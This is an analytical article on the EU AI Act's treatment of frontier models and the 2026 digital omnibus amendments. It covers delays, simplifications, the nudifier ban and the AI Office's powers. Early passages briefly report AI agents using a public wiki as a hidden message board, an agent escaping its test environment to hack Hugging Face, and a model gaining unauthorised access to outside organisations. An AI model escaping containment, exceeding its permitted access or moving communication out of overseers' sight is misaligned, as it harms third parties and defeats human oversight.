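The Commission used tougher language on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The company filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived, Cornelißen reported. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. A public decision on whether OpenAI reported it in time would be better evidence of how the rules are enforced than thirty questionnaires.

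### Virkkunen's defence of the rules in 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, barely featured in the negotiations over the Act. In April 2026 Virkkunen said that the Act covered them "mainly" through its provisions on general-purpose AI, and that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). In June she was firmer, telling Axios that the Act needed no update for agents because its rules do not depend on a particular technology (*5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). Axios added that the law could still fall behind what agents can do.

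That summer OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their systems had attacked outside organisations during tests. One OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

In early September Virkkunen attended a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where the US government was urging other countries not to write new AI rules. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) quotes her telling Axios that American and European protections were converging anyway and that in practice the differences were "not so big". Europe regulates in advance, she argued, while in the United States the rules often come from court cases, and the states have passed hundreds of their own. Stan compared this with Meta's recent settlement with 51 attorneys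 general, which restricted teenagers' use of its apps. The settlement supports her argument on child safety online, but if a model might help someone build a weapon, suing after the damage is a poor substitute for testing the model beforehand.

On 9 October she told Reuters that the Act could deal with rogue AI systems. "We in Europe are well equipped for that," she said of the safety of very capable models, as quoted in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She rejected the complaint from some technology companies that the law was already out of date, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, which carried the Reuters report. Lawmakers had prepared for new developments, she said, by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. (The report gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that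 figure applies to prohibited practices. For general-purpose models it is 3%.)

She also said that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models. This is the most doubtful part of her defence, because the summer's incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". It also quotes an unnamed Commission official who partly agreed, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

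The code gives Virkkunen some support, since its signatories agree to assess risks during development too. But the code is voluntary, and its promises cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. On the official's reading, the Commission can act after an escape but not against the careless testing that allowed it. That is a serious gap, because developers are likely to run powerful models in tests before the safeguards are finished.

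Virkkunen's own remarks that month were less confident than "well equipped" suggests. She told the European Newsroom that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She warned that very serious incidents could occur without proper safeguards, and called for international rules. The Commission was also still building its own means of testing. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she promised a secure platform by the end of 2026 for assessing how to use AI models in cybersecurity.

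Ursula von der Leyen had gone further in her annual State of the Union address on 16 September. She told the Parliament that she would invite the main developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Pacing the frontier means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. The Act lets the Commission keep a dangerous model off the EU market, but gives it no general power to limit how fast companies in California or elsewhere train new ones.

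The two positions are compatible, since Virkkunen was defending the law's authority over models that Europeans use and von der Leyen was talking about how quickly companies build them. But if the Act were enough to manage the risks of frontier models, von der Leyen would have had less reason to ask for the industry's help. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament gave her idea a mixed reception, and that sceptics pointed out that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. Virkkunen put the responsibility on the companies. She told the European Newsroom that developers' warnings that AI could wipe out humanity might be partly marketing, but that a company should not release a system it calls very dangerous.

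## The digital omnibus: from her proposal to the law adopted in 2026

Virkkunen presented the digital omnibus on AI, the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, in Brussels on 19 November 2025. A second bill in the same package dealt mainly with data and privacy law. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the package as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive.

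Virkkunen said the Commission wanted standards, specifications and guidelines in place before the high-risk rules applied. "This is not about backing down from the rules," she told reporters, according to TRT's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. PYMNTS's *EU Calls for 'Cutting Red Tape' for Tech Companies* quotes the press release for the whole package, in which she spoke more broadly about cutting red tape and "giving space for innovation", and promised that users' fundamental rights would remain fully protected.

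The bill contained both a delay and lighter duties, and late standards justify only the delay. A delay ends on a known date, but lawmakers would have to pass a deleted duty again to restore it.

The European Commission gave the official reasons in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Standards and guidance were missing, and member states were late in naming their authorities and the bodies that check products before sale. The Commission estimated that the AI bill would save between €297 million and €433 million, and the whole package up to €5 billion by 2029.

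The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, in which it normally compares different ways of solving a problem. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no options to compare meaningfully. That is hard to accept for the delay, because ministers had spent months arguing over a two-year pause, a date tied to the standards, and no delay at all. Virkkunen had promised at her hearing to run a fitness check of how the digital laws worked together, but the Commission proposed the amendments before completing it. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the check began with a public consultation launched alongside the bill. The Commission had run other consultations that year, including one on the package that drew 513 responses.

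### How the trigger would have worked

Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started in one of two ways:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that companies had adequate support. This could mean harmonised standards, guidelines, or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Annex III duties would start six months after the decision, and Annex I duties twelve months after it.
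2. If the decision came too late, or never came, the duties would start on the backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

| Commission confirms support | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

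In the second row, six months after the decision would be 1 March 2028. The backstop date of 2 December 2027 is earlier, so a company selling CV-sorting software would have to comply from then.

The longest possible delay was 16 months for Annex III, from the original date of 2 August 2026, and 12 months for Annex I, from 2 August 2027.

The backstop addressed some governments' worry, raised in June 2025, that a starting date tied to the standards would never arrive. But the trigger would have left companies unsure of the exact starting date, which SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned could make the rules more complex. The Commission would also have decided for itself what counted as adequate support, and it could have relied on guidelines while standards were still missing. And six months was half the time Virkkunen had said companies needed once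 the standards were finished.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission proposed to clarify that if a company has sold one unit before the starting date, it can go on selling the same model unchanged. The delay therefore gives makers of hiring software up to 16 more months to release products that may never have to meet the high-risk duties. The number of products exempted will depend on what authorities treat as a significant change, since companies update most software often.

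### What the Commission wanted to simplify

The other changes were to the duties themselves. The Act already gave small and medium-sized firms some relief, such as simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines. The Commission wanted to extend much of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm.

The Commission proposed a bigger change to the rules on AI literacy. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI had had to make sure their staff understood it well enough. The Commission wanted to remove this duty and instead oblige itself and the member states to encourage such training. Companies using high-risk systems would have kept their separate training obligations.

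The proposal would also have abolished a registration requirement. A provider can conclude that an AI system used in a sensitive area such as hiring is not high-risk if it performs only a minor task, such as converting applications into a common format. Under the original Act, the provider still had to enter the system in an EU database. Under the proposal, it would only have had to write down its reasoning and show it to an authority on request. That would have saved some paperwork but made it harder for outsiders to find the cases in which companies had exempted themselves.

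The Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed giving providers until 2 February 2027 to comply for systems already on the market by then.

The AI Office would have gained work under the Commission's proposal, which suggests that the aim was not only deregulation. The Commission wanted the Office to be the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. The Office would also have supervised AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that this supervision and a new EU-level test environment would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other posts.

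The reporting cuts that CADE had anticipated in April 2025 turned out to be small. Companies would still have to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents. The Commission proposed only to drop a compulsory template for the monitoring plan.

Virkkunen's denial is therefore convincing on the core high-risk duties. A CV-sorting program, for example, would have had to meet the same requirements for accuracy and training data, only later. Her denial is less convincing on AI literacy and registration, where the Commission wanted to remove obligations on companies.

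### The objections

Rights groups thought the package went much too far. The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025) reported warnings of the "biggest attack on digital rights", with EDRi among the critics. Much of their anger was about the other bill, which Reuters said would let companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI train AI on Europeans' personal data. An unnamed Commission official told Reuters that "simplification is not deregulation". Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection and justice, replied that the changes would preserve the "effectiveness and integrity" of EU data protection law.

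The European Commission argued that the bill should not change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it altered neither the range of systems covered nor the requirements they had to meet. But the Commission did not account for the delay. The Act's rules against bias in hiring programs will not apply until December 2027, so they will not protect an applicant whom a biased program rejects early that year.

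Industry groups were more favourable. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, praised the Commission's "pragmatic approach", according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) called the package "an important signal" but stressed its urgency, reporting that only 8% of its members felt positive about Europe's direction, down from 30% two years earlier. Companies could not rely on the new dates until the Parliament and the Council agreed, and the original dates were less than nine months away. When they reached a deal the following spring, the European Commission answered the charge of slowness by saying that it had made the proposal "only five months ago".

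The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objected that the delay only gained time. The criticism is fair as far as the dates go, since postponing a deadline does not produce standards or inspectors. The Commission replied that it was using the time and listed a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, on subjects from classifying high-risk systems to reporting incidents. Companies had also lacked time. But if the standards came a year after their target of late 2026, Raposo would be right, and the EU would face the same choice again.

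### The negotiations and the vote

The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Negotiations with the Council then stalled over how much of the AI Act should apply to products covered by Annex I, such as lifts, which already have to meet EU safety law. CMS reported that this dispute delayed a deal expected in late April.

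According to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus, European Commission confident of agreement*, the options included classifying fewer product components as high-risk and giving companies guidance on following both laws at once. The Parliament and the Council had also not settled the AI Office's powers, new prohibitions, or the deadline for regulatory sandboxes. Each could hold out for a better text but risked getting no delay, because without an agreement the original high-risk rules would start on 2 August, before the standards were ready.

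The Parliament and the Council reached a compromise, and on 13 May the Council promised in writing to accept it if the Parliament did. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its announcement. About three times as many members abstained as voted against, so the vote is clearer evidence of broad acceptance than of enthusiasm. The Council approved the text on 29 June.

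The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. It was the first formal amendment of the Act, and it took effect six days before the original Annex III deadline. A cautious company would have had to keep preparing for that August deadline until late July.

### What changed between proposal and law

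The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It keeps most of the Commission's ideas but differs on several important points.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I duties | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
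| Marking by generative AI already on the market | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Commission and member states encourage training | Companies must support training, but need not guarantee a particular level |
| Systems the provider considers not high-risk | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Commission to define them later | Set out in the law |
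| "Nudifier" tools | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | Remains fully under the AI Act | Moves to machinery law, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers replaced the trigger with fixed dates, choosing the latest ones the Commission had proposed. The trigger could only have brought those dates forward, so removing it either lengthened the delay or left it unchanged. If the Commission had confirmed support on 1 March 2027, the trigger would have given the public protection from high-risk hiring software three months sooner than the fixed dates, and from AI in products five months sooner. The benefit of fixed dates is that companies know when their duties begin.

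The fixed dates apply even if the standards are late again. In the law's introductory text, the Parliament and the Council told the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but they gave it no power to postpone the rules if it fails, so another delay would require a new law.

Virkkunen's proposal did not include the ban on nudifiers, tools that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system intended for that purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Similar rules cover child sexual abuse material. People who use AI for either purpose also break the law, but those who produce such an image by accident do not.

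Machinery is only partly exempt from the AI Act. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI that performs a safety function in machinery such as industrial robots, but the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law. These must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this properly, manufacturers will have one set of rules to follow and workers will lose little. The deadline is meant to prevent a gap in protection, which could still arise if the Commission is late.

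Lawmakers also made two changes that benefit makers of other products and were not in the original proposal. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or to improve performance does not make a product high-risk unless the AI's failure would endanger people. They also required the Commission to decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough for it to limit some of the AI Act's requirements.

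On other points the Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission. They kept the registration that Virkkunen had wanted to abolish and a duty on companies to support AI literacy. The Commission had proposed letting more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI, but the law allows this only where it is "strictly necessary". Small mid-caps received most of the proposed relief, but not the lower maximum fine for prohibited practices.

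They also spelled out the AI Office's powers to supervise AI systems. It can enter and seal a company's premises in the EU, demand access to a system, and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers are separate from those the Commission already had over general-purpose models. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

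Virkkunen got the delay she had asked for, at its maximum length. But the Parliament and the Council were mainly responsible for the treatment of machinery, which some critics oppose, and they also deserve the credit for the nudifier ban.

### The progress report of November 2026

Virkkunen sent the Parliament and the Council her second annual progress report in autumn 2026. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published on 4 November, presented the digital omnibus package as one of her main achievements, with "a clear path for developing responsible AI in Europe". It also highlighted the help desk for companies covered by the AI Act.

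The Commission's examples of enforcement came from other fields, including the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and cybersecurity law. This is partly because the report covers the year to 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

Virkkunen intends to continue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of EU digital law, both the laws that apply across the economy and those for particular industries. In its announcement, the Commission did not say which laws she would change next or whether she would reopen the AI Act. Its target for cutting administrative burdens runs until the end of 2029, so it has plenty of time to make further proposals.

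Even without another amendment, the rules for AI in products are unfinished. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product-safety law, and until 2 August to decide which overlapping requirements it will limit. Some manufacturers may therefore not know exactly what they must do until a year before their duties begin.
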